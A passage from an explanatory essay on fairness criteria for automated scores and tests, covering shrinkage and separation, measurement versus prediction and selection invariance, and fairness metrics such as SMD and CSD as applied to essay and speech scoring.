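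The exception cannot occur when different distributions of the target always produce different distributions of the score. This is the case if the score equals the true score plus normal (bell-shaped) noise that is independent of both the true score and the group. Adding such noise never turns two different distributions into the same one. If the true scores differ in their average, so do the scores. If they have the same average but different variances, the scores also have different variances, since the noise adds the same amount to both. The full proof uses the characteristic function, a transform that identifies each distribution uniquely. Adding independent noise multiplies the transform of the true scores by the transform of the noise. For normal noise, that second transform is never zero, so dividing by it recovers the distribution of true scores.

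The exception can apply again when a cut-off is used. If two groups have normally distributed true scores with the same average of 3.5, but one group's scores are more spread out, the score without the cut-off violates independence. With a cut-off of 3.5, half of each group still passes.

### Separation and accuracy

A scorer has to estimate a student's true score from evidence, such as the features of one essay. The most accurate estimate generally violates separation, and a simple model shows by how much.

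Suppose that two equally large groups have average true scores of 3.75 (group a) and 3.25 (group b), a gap of 0.5 points. The overall average is 3.5. Within each group, true scores T are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The evidence X is the true score plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 in both groups.

Taking X at face value would be a mistake. Someone with evidence of 5 might be a 4.5 student who was lucky with the essay topic, or a 5.5 student who was unlucky. There are more 4.5 students than 5.5 students, so luck is the likelier explanation. On average, people with very high evidence have true scores closer to the mean, and so do people with very low evidence. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Kelley's formula, a standard result in test theory, gives the best estimate:

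estimated T = μ + r(X − μ),

where μ is the mean and r is the reliability of the evidence. Here r is 1 / (1 + 0.5625) = 0.64, the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the evidence. The formula keeps 64% of a student's distance from the mean and treats the other 36% as luck. With r = 1 there would be no noise and no shrinking, and with r = 0 everybody would get the mean.

The formula does not specify which mean to use, and the choice changes the results. A group-blind scorer shrinks all students towards the common mean of 3.5, while a group-aware scorer shrinks students in group a towards 3.75 and those in group b towards 3.25.

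| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Average group-blind score | 3.66 | 3.34 |
| Average group-aware score | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Average group-blind score of students whose true score is 4 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Average group-aware score of students whose true score is 4 | 3.91 | 3.73 |

The group-blind score satisfies separation because it depends only on the evidence, and students with the same true score have the same distribution of evidence in both groups. But it pulls each group 36% of the way towards the common mean. Each group's average lies 0.25 points from that mean, so the score is wrong by 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 points on average, too high for group b and too low for group a. The group-aware score removes these average errors by pulling scores towards each group's own mean instead. But those means are 0.5 points apart, so the scores of equally able students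 from different groups now differ by 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 points.

Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment*, derive the general form of the group-blind half of this. If the best linear predictor of the true score satisfies separation, it misses each group's average by a fixed share of that group's distance from the overall mean. The share is 1 minus the squared correlation between predicted and true scores. Strictly, the most accurate group-blind line in the example has a slope of 0.65 rather than 0.64, because pooling the groups spreads the true scores slightly more, but the average errors still round to 0.09. A check that compares average machine scores with average human ratings can therefore flag a scorer for bias even when the scorer treats equally able students alike.

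Separation reduces overall accuracy only slightly here. The typical error (root mean squared error) is 0.607 points for the group-blind score and 0.600 for the group-aware one. The two scores distribute their errors differently. The group-aware score gets the weaker group's average right by scoring its members below equally able members of the other group, and people disagree about whether that is acceptable.

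A scorer could avoid both problems by reporting X without shrinking it. Separation then holds, and both group averages are right, but the typical error rises to 0.75. Test providers sometimes undo part of the shrinkage. According to Johnson and McCaffrey, ETS, a large American testing company, often rescaled its automated scores to have the same mean and variance as human ratings, which increases their spread. In their linear model, this removes the average group errors entirely if the machine scores correlate with true scores as strongly as human ratings do.

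A flexible model trained for accuracy can shrink scores towards each group's mean even without group membership as an input, if an essay's vocabulary and errors indicate the writer's first language. The gap between equally able students is then between 0 and 0.18, depending on how well the model can predict the group.

Better evidence reduces the conflict between the criteria. If the scorer averages four essays per student and the errors are independent across essays, reliability rises from 0.64 to 0.88 and the 0.18-point gap falls to 0.06.

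### Equal scores that mean different things

Comparing students with the same score, instead of the same true score, also gives a gap of 0.18 points. Suppose a student from each group has evidence of 3.5, so both get a group-blind score of 3.5. By Kelley's formula, the expected true score is 3.59 for the student from group a and 3.41 for the student from group b. The group-blind score therefore violates sufficiency by as much as the group-aware score violates separation. The group-aware score satisfies sufficiency, because students with the same group-aware score have the same distribution of true scores in both groups.

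*Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) derives this gap for psychological tests that add up the answers to several questions. If reliability is the same in both groups, people from different groups with equal test scores differ in their expected trait level by the difference in group means times (1 − reliability). This contradicts some professional guidance, such as the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations' 2013 statement that raw scores are comparable across groups if people with the same level of the trait have the same expected answers. Sočan shows that comparing two individuals by their scores also requires equal group means and equal reliability.

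If reliability differs between groups, the gap between their expected true scores at the same level of evidence depends on that level. Suppose the evidence has a reliability of 0.64 in group a and 0.5 in group b. Among students with evidence of 2, the groups' expected true scores are almost identical. At 3.5 they differ by 0.22 points and at 5 by 0.43, because a high mark from the less reliable measurement is more likely to be due to luck.

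Such gaps can be small in practice. Sočan reanalysed a ten-question resilience scale on which people with more education scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the underlying trait. The scale's reliability was 0.79 for them and 0.84 for people with less education. Sočan tentatively treats gaps of up to 0.2 standard deviations as negligible, and the gap at equal scores exceeded that limit only for people who scored 12 or less out of 40. The gap of 0.18 in the essay example would also be negligible by that standard, though it could still decide the result for a student near a cut-off.

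### Millsap's result on measurement and prediction

Educational testers met the same conflict when defining bias in admission tests. One definition, measurement invariance, requires that people with the same ability have the same distribution of test scores in every group, which is separation with ability as the target. Another, prediction invariance, of which Cleary's criterion is an example, requires that the same line predict later performance from test scores in every group.

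In 1997 the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed that measurement invariance and prediction invariance generally conflict when groups differ in average ability. Borsboom (2006) summarises the result in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*: under realistic conditions, a test with prediction invariance must have measurement bias, and a test with measurement invariance will generally have different prediction lines for different groups.

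Suppose X in the essay model is now an admission test, and that students' first-year grades equal their true scores on average in both groups. The test is fair as a measurement, but among students who score 3.5, those in group a average 3.59 in their first year and those in group b average 3.41. A single prediction line for both groups would predict grades that are too low for group a and too high for group b, so the test would fail Cleary's criterion. To pass, it would have to give members of group b 0.28 points less than equally able members of group a (0.18 divided by the slope of 0.64). A test that marks one group down can therefore look unbiased to someone who checks only its predictions.

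Borsboom complained that psychologists had ignored this. In 1999, two years after Millsap's paper, the main American standards for testing still described a test as unbiased, under one widely accepted definition, if its prediction lines were the same across groups. Borsboom argued that equal lines are a reason to look for measurement bias, whereas others had concluded from the rarity of different lines that test bias was no longer a scientific issue. His conclusion follows only if the groups differ in average ability, which test scores alone cannot establish if the test may be biased.

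Later evidence does not support the premise that prediction lines rarely differ. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) cite studies in which standardised tests predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for ethnic minorities. They then examined both kinds of invariance in SAT data on Black, Hispanic and white students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. Nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences in the height of the prediction lines were no longer significant after a correction for noise in the test scores. One would expect this from regression to the mean, but such corrections also make estimates less precise, which by itself makes fewer differences significant.

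They also found signs of measurement bias in the mathematics test. They rejected measurement invariance in 74.5% of the comparisons between Black and white students, each of which covered one year's intake at one college. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than white students with the same estimated ability. That estimate depends on the assumption that at least one of the other measures, such as school grades, works the same way for both groups. If the estimate is right, the SAT data have neither kind of invariance. Millsap's result allows this, because it only rules out having both kinds when average abilities differ.

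## What takes the place of false positives and false negatives?

A score can produce false positives and false negatives only once someone sets a cut-off. If an essay that deserves a 5 gets a 2, it wrongly fails at a cut-off of 3, 4 or 5 and gets the right result at 2 or 6. So an error in a score has a size and a direction. For whole marks, the size is the number of cut-offs that give a wrong result. The direction determines whether those results are false positives or false negatives.

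Researchers have not settled on one replacement for error rates. *FairMT* (2025) lists four kinds of fairness measure commonly used for regression, and *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks* (2024) found no earlier work on whether such measures agree. The measures often disagree, mainly because some compare people who deserve the same mark and others compare whole groups.

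### Average errors by group

The simplest measures average the errors within each group:

- Mean absolute error: E[|S − Y| | A = a]
- Mean squared error: E[(S − Y)² | A = a]
- Mean signed error: E[S − Y | A = a]

One error of three marks counts as much as three errors of one mark under absolute error, and as much as nine under squared error. Neither measure shows whether scores are too high or too low. A scorer that marks every essay one mark too low has the same absolute and squared error as one that marks half the essays one mark too high and half one mark too low. The mean signed error is −1 for the first scorer and 0 for the second, because the second scorer's errors cancel out, but it is also 0 for a perfect scorer.

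*FairMT* calls equal mean absolute errors "error parity". This requirement differs from separation, as the university example from the first section shows. The classifier there met equalised odds exactly. Of 100 applicants in each group, it wrongly rejected 12 and wrongly admitted 4 in group a, and wrongly rejected 6 and wrongly admitted 7 in group b. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the mean absolute error is 0.16 in group a and 0.13 in group b, and the mean signed error is −0.08 in group a and +0.01 in group b. The classifier treats equally qualified people alike, but group a has more qualified applicants, for whom the only possible error is a wrongful rejection.

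*FairMT* also argues that narrowing the gap in errors between groups brings their score distributions closer together, but that cannot be true in general. As a scorer's errors shrink to zero, its score distributions approach the distributions of the target, so any real difference between the groups remains in the scores.

### Bounded group loss

Requiring equal errors has an awkward consequence. Suppose a scorer is wrong by 0.5 marks on average in group a and by 0.8 in group b. The easiest way to make these equal is to mark group a less accurately, which helps nobody. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this with bounded group loss, which sets a ceiling, ζ, on the average loss in every group:

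E[ℓ(Y, S) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a,

where ℓ is any chosen measure of loss, such as the absolute or squared error. With a ceiling of 0.7, the scorer has to improve for group b and can stay as it is for group a. Training a model under this constraint amounts to minimising the loss of the worst-served group while keeping the overall loss low. If no available model gets below the ceiling for some group, Agarwal and colleagues suggest collecting more data on that group or finding features that describe its members better.

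The definition is meant for services such as speech and face recognition, where every group should get a system that works. The direction of an error matters little there, but it matters a great deal for marks. A scorer that gives one mark too many to group a and one too few to group b still meets a ceiling of one mark. The definition also gives no guidance on how to choose the ceiling.

### Agreement by group

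Test providers usually describe accuracy by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the measure of agreement with human raters mentioned earlier. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics* gives a formula that also works for unrounded scores:

QWK = 2 Cov(S, H) / (Var(S) + Var(H) + (S̄ − H̄)²),

where H is the human rating and a bar means an average. This is the same as 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the expression in the lower half of the fraction. An auditor can calculate it separately for each group, but the results are hard to compare, because that expression depends on how much the group's marks vary.

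Suppose a scorer adds random error with a variance of 0.25 to the human ratings in both groups. If the ratings have a variance of 1 in group a, QWK for that group is 2 / 2.25 = 0.89. If they have a variance of 0.25 in group b, because most of its members write at a similar level, QWK is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. According to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), providers commonly treat 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value for a scorer as a whole. If the same threshold were applied to each group, the scorer would pass for group a and fail for group b, although its errors have the same variance in both.

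### The standardised mean difference

The most common fairness check, in the experience of Johnson and McCaffrey, who wrote the chapter on fairness in Yaneva and von Davier's book, is the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average S in the group − average H in the group) / standard deviation.

David Williamson and colleagues recommended in 2012 that the absolute value of the standardised mean difference (SMD) should stay below 0.10 in every group. They proposed three other checks, including whether machine and human marks are equally closely related in each group, but set no explicit targets for them. A competition to build scorers for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American testing programme, required the SMD as its only test of fairness.

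Papers differ on which standard deviation to use. Williamson and colleagues pooled the group's human and machine standard deviations, while Johnson and McCaffrey think the human one alone may suit a machine that replaces human raters. A variant, the difference of standardised means, converts all human ratings and all machine scores to standard deviations from their own overall averages, then compares the two within each group. The conversion gives both sets of scores the same overall average and spread. RSMTool adopted this variant in version 7 because the older calculation was very sensitive to the distribution of scores.

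Both versions can differ from zero when separation holds, because an imperfect scorer pulls marks towards the mean. The plain SMD fits sufficiency better. If a score equals the expected true score given the evidence and satisfies sufficiency, its average error is zero in every group, so an average clearly different from zero counts against sufficiency. But an average of zero does not establish sufficiency, since a scorer could mark a group's weak essays too high and its strong ones too low.

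### Three measures from one study

Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, proposed separate measures for different questions about errors. Each measure is the R² of a linear regression that predicts a scorer's errors from group membership. R² is the share of the variance in the errors that the regression explains.

| Measure | What the regression explains | What explains it | Reported value |
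|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy | Squared error, (S − H)² | Group | R² |
| Overall score difference | Signed error, S − H | Group | R² |
| Conditional score difference (CSD) | Signed error, S − H | Human rating and group | Increase in R² over the human rating alone |

A larger value means that group membership matters more. The name "overall score accuracy" is therefore confusing, because a high value means that accuracy is unequal across groups. The measures are still in use. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, for example, used them to compare three scoring models.

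Only CSD approximates separation, because only CSD compares people with the same human rating. Loukina, Biggs and Madnani, in *Source code for rsmtool.fairness_utils*, implement it by treating each rating as a separate category. The model is

S − H = αₕ + βₐ + noise,

with one α for each human rating h and one β for each group a. Since H is fixed within a category, equal βs mean that people with the same rating get the same machine score on average, whatever their group.

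This is weaker than separation in two ways. First, it compares only averages, so it misses a scorer that is less dependable for one group, a difference that overall score accuracy would reveal. Second, the model allows each group only one β for the whole scale. Suppose a scorer gives group b half a mark less than group a at a rating of 2, and half a mark more at a rating of 4. With equal numbers of people at both ratings, the differences cancel and CSD is again zero. An auditor could catch this by letting β vary with the rating, but the code does not do so.

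R² also doesn't measure the size of the gap in marks. If a scorer is exact for group a and 0.1 marks too low for everyone in group b, group membership explains all of the variance in its errors, and the overall score difference is 100%. A much worse scorer, with large random errors and a gap of half a mark between the groups, could have a far lower R². The βs are in marks, so they are worth reporting alongside the R².

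### Four simulated scorers

To see how the measures behave, Loukina and colleagues needed scorers whose treatment of groups they already knew. They used recordings from a large test of spoken English, in which each person answered six questions for up to a minute each. Human raters marked each answer from 1 to 4. The study covered speakers of six first languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish), with 742 people per language and a total of 26,710 responses. They used three-quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing. Having equal numbers from each language ruled out one common source of bias, the under-representation of a group in the training data.

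The groups differed widely in proficiency. German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29. Of the German speakers' answers, 41% got the top mark, compared with 2% of the Japanese speakers'.

Each simulated scorer was a linear regression that predicted the human rating from artificial or background information:

- The random scorer used a random number.
- The near-perfect scorer used the human rating plus a little noise (standard deviation 0.2).
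- The good scorer used the human rating plus more noise (standard deviation 0.5).
- The country scorer used only the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test.

The first three had no information about language. The country scorer based its scores on where people came from, without using what they said, so a useful fairness measure should distinguish it from the others. The table shows results on the test data. The columns for German and Japanese speakers give the difference of standardised means, which the study calls the SMD, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

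| Scorer | Correlation with human rating | German | Japanese | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | −0.78 | 0.63 | 2.0% | 18.9% | n.s. |
| Near-perfect | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.02 | n.s. | 1.2% | n.s. |
| Good | 0.83 | −0.13 | 0.11 | 0.3% | 5.8% | n.s. |
| Country | 0.44 | 0.93 | −0.70 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |

The good scorer exceeded the 0.10 limit for two groups, appearing to under-score German speakers and over-score Japanese speakers. It pulled high marks down and low marks up, which affected German speakers because many had high marks and Japanese speakers because many had low ones. For a linear scorer that does not use group membership, the standardised difference should be about (1 − the correlation) times the group's distance from the overall average, in the opposite direction. German speakers were about 0.8 standard deviations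 above average, and 0.17 × 0.8 gives roughly the 0.13 in the table. These false alarms come from the newer version of RSMTool, so its change of formula did not remove the sensitivity to score distributions.

To confirm the explanation, Loukina and colleagues drew a subset of 2,700 test responses in which every language had the same distribution of human ratings. The three blind scorers' differences all fell below 0.02, and all three regression measures became insignificant for them. For the country scorer, the overall score difference rose to 35.2% and CSD to 35.4%. The two are nearly equal because holding the ratings fixed makes little difference once their distribution is the same for every language. An auditor could match responses this way instead of using CSD, but matching discards data. About 80% of the matched responses had a rating of 3, and only 1% had a rating of 1, or four or five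 per language.

On overall score difference, the country scorer did better than the near-perfect one (0.2% against 1.2%). It predicted roughly the average mark for each country, so its errors for each language averaged out to almost nothing, even though it gave a fluent and a halting speaker from the same country the same mark. Its lead over the near-perfect scorer is also partly due to the use of R², because the near-perfect scorer's errors were so small that a trivial difference between groups explained a noticeable share of them. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the groups' average errors typically differed from the overall average by about 0.02 marks for the near-perfect scorer and 0.03 for the country scorer. The figure for the good scorer was about 0.10, so the country scorer's advantage over that one was real.

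The plain SMD would have been just as misleading, because it also depends on average errors in marks. It would have been close to zero for the country scorer in every language. The standardised version gave 0.93 for German speakers only because the country scorer's marks varied little and standardising spread them out.

CSD flagged the country scorer but not the other three. The random scorer had a low CSD because its marks don't depend on anything, which satisfies separation. A low CSD therefore counts in a scorer's favour only if the scorer is also accurate.

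The false alarm about the good scorer was partly justified. If a provider replaced human raters with that scorer, German speakers' average would fall from 3.35 to 3.16, which would matter to anyone comparing old and new results. The remedy is to make the scorer more accurate for everybody, especially at the ends of the scale. Loukina and colleagues point out that looking for something peculiar in how it handles German speakers would be a waste of time.

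### A real scoring engine

The researchers then tested a real engine. It transcribed the speech automatically, measured 77 features of delivery, grammar and vocabulary, and combined them in a regression. Its marks correlated at 0.71 with the human ratings. Its overall score difference was 1.7%, and its CSD was 6.2%.

These are the estimated differences in marks, compared with Spanish speakers:

| First language | Average human rating | Difference in average error | Difference at equal human rating |
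|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | −0.11 | +0.16 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | +0.06 | n.s. |
| Korean | 2.63 | +0.06 | −0.11 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | +0.09 | −0.10 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | n.s. | −0.33 |

For German, Korean and Chinese speakers, the difference in marks changes sign when the comparison is limited to people with the same human rating. Overall, the engine seemed to treat German speakers worse than Spanish speakers, by 0.11 marks. Among people with the same human rating, it gave German speakers 0.16 marks more than Spanish speakers. The engine tended to give marks closer to the middle of the scale, which lowered German speakers' marks as a group and hid this advantage. The standardised difference for German speakers was 0.08, so the usual check would not have flagged them.

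However, the differences at equal human rating follow the order of the groups' average ratings quite closely, which suggests another possible cause. Two human raters' marks for the same answer correlated at only 0.66. If ratings are that noisy, German speakers who got a 3 were probably somewhat better on average than Japanese speakers who got a 3, and even a perfectly fair engine would have given them higher marks. Loukina and colleagues knew that human ratings contain error but treated them as the truth for simplicity. Their figures show that the overall and conditional measures can point in opposite directions, but they are weaker evidence of how far this engine favoured German speakers.

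They also tried two alternative engines. The first used a separate model for each language. Its overall score difference was no longer significant, because each model centred its predictions on its own group's average, but its CSD more than doubled to 13.5%. For the second, they looked for features whose values differed between languages among people with the same human rating, which *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) calls differential feature functioning. Removing every feature for which language explained more than 3% of the variance left 34 of the 77. CSD fell to 3.0%, but the overall score difference rose to 4.5% and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

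Loukina and colleagues conclude that no measure is more important than the others in principle. If a system operates separately in many countries and nobody compares scores between them, equal accuracy may matter most. But they consider a large CSD unacceptable in a high-stakes international test, where speakers of different languages compete on the same scale.

### The scale problem

All the measures above subtract one mark from another, so they assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. A rubric guarantees only the order of the marks. Assigning them different numbers in the same order can change the size of a gap between groups, and sometimes its direction.

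Suppose several essays all deserve a 3 on a four-point scale. The scorer gives a 3 to every essay from group a, but gives a 1 to half the essays from group b and a 4 to the rest. Group b averages 2.5, so the scorer seems to under-score it by half a mark. Now suppose the examiners decide the top grade represents a much bigger achievement and relabel it 7. Every essay keeps its place in the order, but group b now averages 4, so the scorer seems to over-score it by a whole mark.

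The pass rates show why this happens. The gap between two averages is a weighted sum of the gaps in pass rates:

average in a − average in b = Σ (step up to grade c) × (share of a at c or above − share of b at c or above),

where the sum runs over the cut-offs c. In the example, the gaps in pass rates are +50, +50 and −50 percentage points at cut-offs of 2, 3 and 4. With equal steps of 1 they add up to 0.5 marks in favour of group a. Relabelling the top grade as 7 makes the last step 4, and the sum becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1.

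Relabelling changes the steps but not the pass rates. If one group has at least as high a pass rate at every cut-off, no relabelling that keeps the grades in order can put the other group ahead. If each group is ahead at some cut-off, some such relabelling will reverse the gap. Nielsen (2015), in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, states this result for test scores in general. Independence and separation avoid the problem because they compare pass rates directly. In the example, separation fails both before and after the relabelling, and the size of the failure at each cut-off stays the same.

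The size of a gap can depend on how grades are spaced, even when its direction does not. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) gives an example with 20 Black students, 20 white students and four grades. Two students of each race get the lowest grade and two get the highest. Of the remaining 16 of each race, 14 Black students get the second-lowest grade and two get the second-highest, and these numbers are reversed for white students. With evenly spaced grades, the gap between the averages is 0.73 standard deviations. With other spacings, it can be anything from almost 0 to almost 1.20. Whether a gap falls within a fixed limit, such as 0.10 standard deviations, therefore depends on a convention about spacing.

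How much this matters in real data depends on the comparison. Nielsen examined gaps in American test scores by race and family income, and often found that no relabelling could reverse a gap measured at one time. Changes in gaps over time were much easier to reverse. For one reading test, a scale that differed from the published one by only 0.15 standard deviations at some point could reverse the estimated trend. The SMD and the overall score difference are more like those trends than like single gaps, because comparing two groups' average errors means subtracting the gap in their human ratings from the gap in their machine scores, and relabelling can change both.

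One alternative is to use only the order of the scores. *Ordinal Approaches to Decomposing Between-group Test Score Disparities* (Quinn and Ho, 2020) uses a statistic called V. Like pairwise statistical parity, V depends only on how often a member of one group outscores a member of the other. Relabelling the scores without changing their order does not affect V, and for normally distributed scores with equal spread, V equals the ordinary gap in standard deviations. But like pairwise parity, V can fail to detect a difference between groups, and it is zero in the example with the relabelled top grade.

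The scale problem is less serious when the numbers themselves have consequences. If a school adds essay marks to a total, a student who loses a mark loses one point, however much better the writing has to be to earn a 4 instead of a 3. The average error in marks then measures something students lose. Relabelling is a bigger concern when an auditor uses the same average to measure how much writing ability the scorer has failed to recognise.

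## If a score is fair, are the pass-or-fail decisions made from it fair too?

Once a school sets a pass mark, every score becomes a pass or a fail, and the criteria for classifiers apply again. A score that satisfies independence gives decisions that satisfy demographic parity at any pass mark, because independence requires the same share of each group to score above every cut-off. A score that satisfies separation can still give decisions that appear to violate equalised odds, because an auditor checking them has to merge the true grades into those that deserve a pass and those that don't. The earlier example of low, middle and high students showed how this merging can make equal treatment look unequal.

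Suppose essays have true levels of 2, 3 or 4, and levels 3 and 4 deserve to pass. In both groups, a machine passes 20% of level 2 essays, 60% of level 3 essays and 95% of level 4 essays, so separation holds. But more of group a's deserving essays are at level 4:

| True level | Chance of a pass | Share of group a's deserving essays | Share of group b's deserving essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
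| 4 | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| True positive rate | | 81% | 67% |

The machine wrongly fails 19% of the deserving essays in group a and 33% in group b, even though essays of the same level always have the same chance of passing. Both groups have a false positive rate of 20%, but only because every undeserving essay in the example is at level 2. If some were at level 1, and the machine passed 2% of those, the group with the larger share of level 1 essays among its undeserving ones would have the lower false positive rate.

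Here too, the gap comes from merging true levels, not from cutting the score. Sufficiency still holds after true levels are merged, but cutting the score can break it. Students with the same score may be equally likely to deserve a pass in both groups. But if group a's passing students mostly score far above the pass mark and group b's mostly score just above it, a pass is stronger evidence of merit in group a.

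### Measurement invariance and selection invariance

In 2008, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, proved that such gaps are the normal result of using a fair test to select people from groups that differ in ability. By a fair test they meant one with measurement invariance, which is separation with ability as the target. They compared this with selection invariance, which requires four rates to be equal across groups:

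- sensitivity, the share of suitable people whom the test accepts (the true positive rate);
- specificity, the share of unsuitable people whom it rejects (1 minus the false positive rate);
- positive predictive value, the share of accepted people who are suitable;
- negative predictive value, the share of rejected people who are unsuitable.

Several colleagues whom they asked thought that measurement invariance implied selection invariance.

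The proof assumes that ability follows a normal distribution in each group, with the same spread but different averages. It also assumes that test scores rise linearly with ability, with normally distributed noise added, and that everyone faces the same cut-off. The group with the higher average then has the higher sensitivity and positive predictive value, and the other group has the higher specificity and negative predictive value. The test therefore accepts a larger share of the suitable members of the stronger group and rejects a larger share of the unsuitable members of the weaker one.

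The model from the discussion of shrinkage shows how large the gaps can be. Average true scores were 3.75 in group a and 3.25 in group b, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a reliability of 0.64. If a true score of 3.5 deserves a pass and the pass mark is also 3.5, the rates are:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 77% |
| Specificity | 77% | 82% |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 74% |
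| Negative predictive value | 74% | 84% |

Sensitivity and specificity differ between the groups because mistakes are concentrated near the pass mark. In this model, a student whose true score is 0.25 points above the mark fails 37% of the time, while a student 1.5 points above it fails 2% of the time. Group b's deserving students tend to be closer to the mark than group a's, so more of them fail. Among undeserving students, group a's tend to be closer, so more of them pass by luck.

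The proof shows how each rate changes as a group's average ability rises. The positive predictive value is the share of accepted people who are suitable. When the average rises slightly, the number of people grows fastest, in proportion, at the highest abilities. Accepted people who are suitable have a higher average ability than accepted people as a whole, because the whole group includes unsuitable people. The number of suitable accepted people therefore grows proportionally faster than the total number accepted, and the positive predictive value rises. The roles of score and ability are interchangeable in this model, so the same argument applies to sensitivity.

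Borsboom and his co-authors also simulated two equally large groups whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart. They selected the top 5% or the top 25% of everyone, and varied the reliability of the test from 1.00 down to 0.70. Sensitivity consistently differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and positive predictive value differed by up to 20 points for the less reliable tests. Specificity and negative predictive value differed less, and seriously only when they selected the top 25%.

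A test's published reliability can make the problem look smaller than it is. Reliability is a share of variance, so it falls when the people taking the test resemble one another. Borsboom and colleagues point out that students choose where to apply partly based on their SAT scores. The test may therefore be much less reliable among the applicants a college selects from than in the general population.

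### Can different cut-offs or better measurement close the gap?

In the model above, the school could raise the pass mark to 3.57 for group a and lower it to 3.43 for group b. Sensitivity and specificity would then be about 80% in both groups, so the decisions would satisfy equalised odds. But equalising these rates requires giving equally able students different chances of passing. A student with a true score of exactly 3.5 would pass 46% of the time in group a and 54% in group b. The positive predictive values would also move further apart, to 85% and 72%. No pair of cut-offs could make all four rates equal, because an imperfect yes-or-no decision cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency when the groups have different shares of deserving students.

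Borsboom and colleagues prefer to measure more precisely near the cut-off, for instance by giving extra questions to everyone whose first result is close to it. They call this the dog bone method because a plot of scores against ability is then narrow in the middle, like a dog bone. The method keeps a single cut-off and treats equally able people alike. They had not tested it and left open how many extra questions it would take.

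For essays, the equivalent would be a second marking of borderline scripts. In the first example, if this raised the pass rate of level 3 essays from 60% to 90%, the true positive rates would be 93% and 91%, and the gap between them would shrink from 14 points to 2.

### How general is the result?

Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, showed that the conflict does not depend on normal distributions or on a straight-line relation between ability and score. The test only has to treat equally able people alike and accept more able people more often. The groups' ability distributions must have the same basic shape, but their averages and spreads may differ. That shape must be log-concave, as it is for normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

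If the spreads are equal, the stronger group always has the higher positive predictive value. It also has the higher sensitivity, unless the upper tail of the distribution is exponential. In an exponential tail, the people above a point are spread out in the same way wherever that point is, so suitable people are equally far from the cut-off in both groups.

They also corrected an error in the 2008 paper, which had reversed the direction of some gaps for groups with different spreads. The direction depends partly on how far each group's average is from the threshold for suitability, measured in that group's own standard deviations, so groups with equal averages can still have different error rates. If the threshold is above the shared average, as it is in most competitive selection, the group with the wider spread has the higher sensitivity, because more of its suitable members are far above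 the threshold.

The condition on shape matters too. Suppose all of group a's essays are at level 3, while half of group b's are at level 1 and half at level 4. Group a has the higher average, but the machine in the first example passes 60% of group a's deserving essays and 95% of group b's.

Heesen and Romeijn compare the result with the better-known conflict between separation and sufficiency for yes-or-no outcomes, which Kleinberg and his co-authors and Alexandra Chouldechova proved in similar forms. That conflict still allows either equal error rates or equal predictive values across groups. But if a test has measurement invariance, both error rates and both predictive values generally differ between groups.

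### What a gap in error rates can tell an auditor

The distance from the cut-off also matters when the outcome really is yes or no. Suppose a judge detains every defendant whose risk of rearrest is at least 50%, and the risk estimates are exactly right:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 50 people with a risk of 10% | 50 people with a risk of 40% |
| Detained | 50 people with a risk of 60% | 50 people with a risk of 60% |
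| Released and not rearrested | 45 | 30 |
| Detained who would not have been rearrested | 20 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 20/65 = 31% | 20/50 = 40% |

The judge detains the same number of people in each group, at the same risk, and wrongly detains 20 people in each. The false positive rates differ only because the people the judge releases in group b are riskier, so fewer of them count as correct releases.

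This problem is known as infra-marginality, because the error rates depend on people far from the decision margin. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel made it a central criticism of equalised odds in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They argue that a decision-maker who holds everyone to the same standard of risk will usually produce unequal error rates, so unequal rates are poor evidence of discrimination.

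The criticism is strongest when the risks are known to be accurate. An auditor who sees only a gap in error rates cannot tell whether it comes from a biased score or from different distributions of risk. Equal error rates are just as ambiguous. In the first essay example, the machine could raise group b's true positive rate to group a's 81% by passing 77.5% of group b's level 3 essays and only 60% of group a's. An audit of true positive rates would then find no gap, even though equally good essays would pass at different rates depending on the group.

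A gap can also do harm whatever its cause. In the original example, a third of group b's deserving essays still fail. Borsboom and colleagues worry that if more of the people accepted from a minority group turn out to be unsuitable, others may take this as support for their prejudices, which could make it harder for later members of the group to succeed.

### New York City's test for scores

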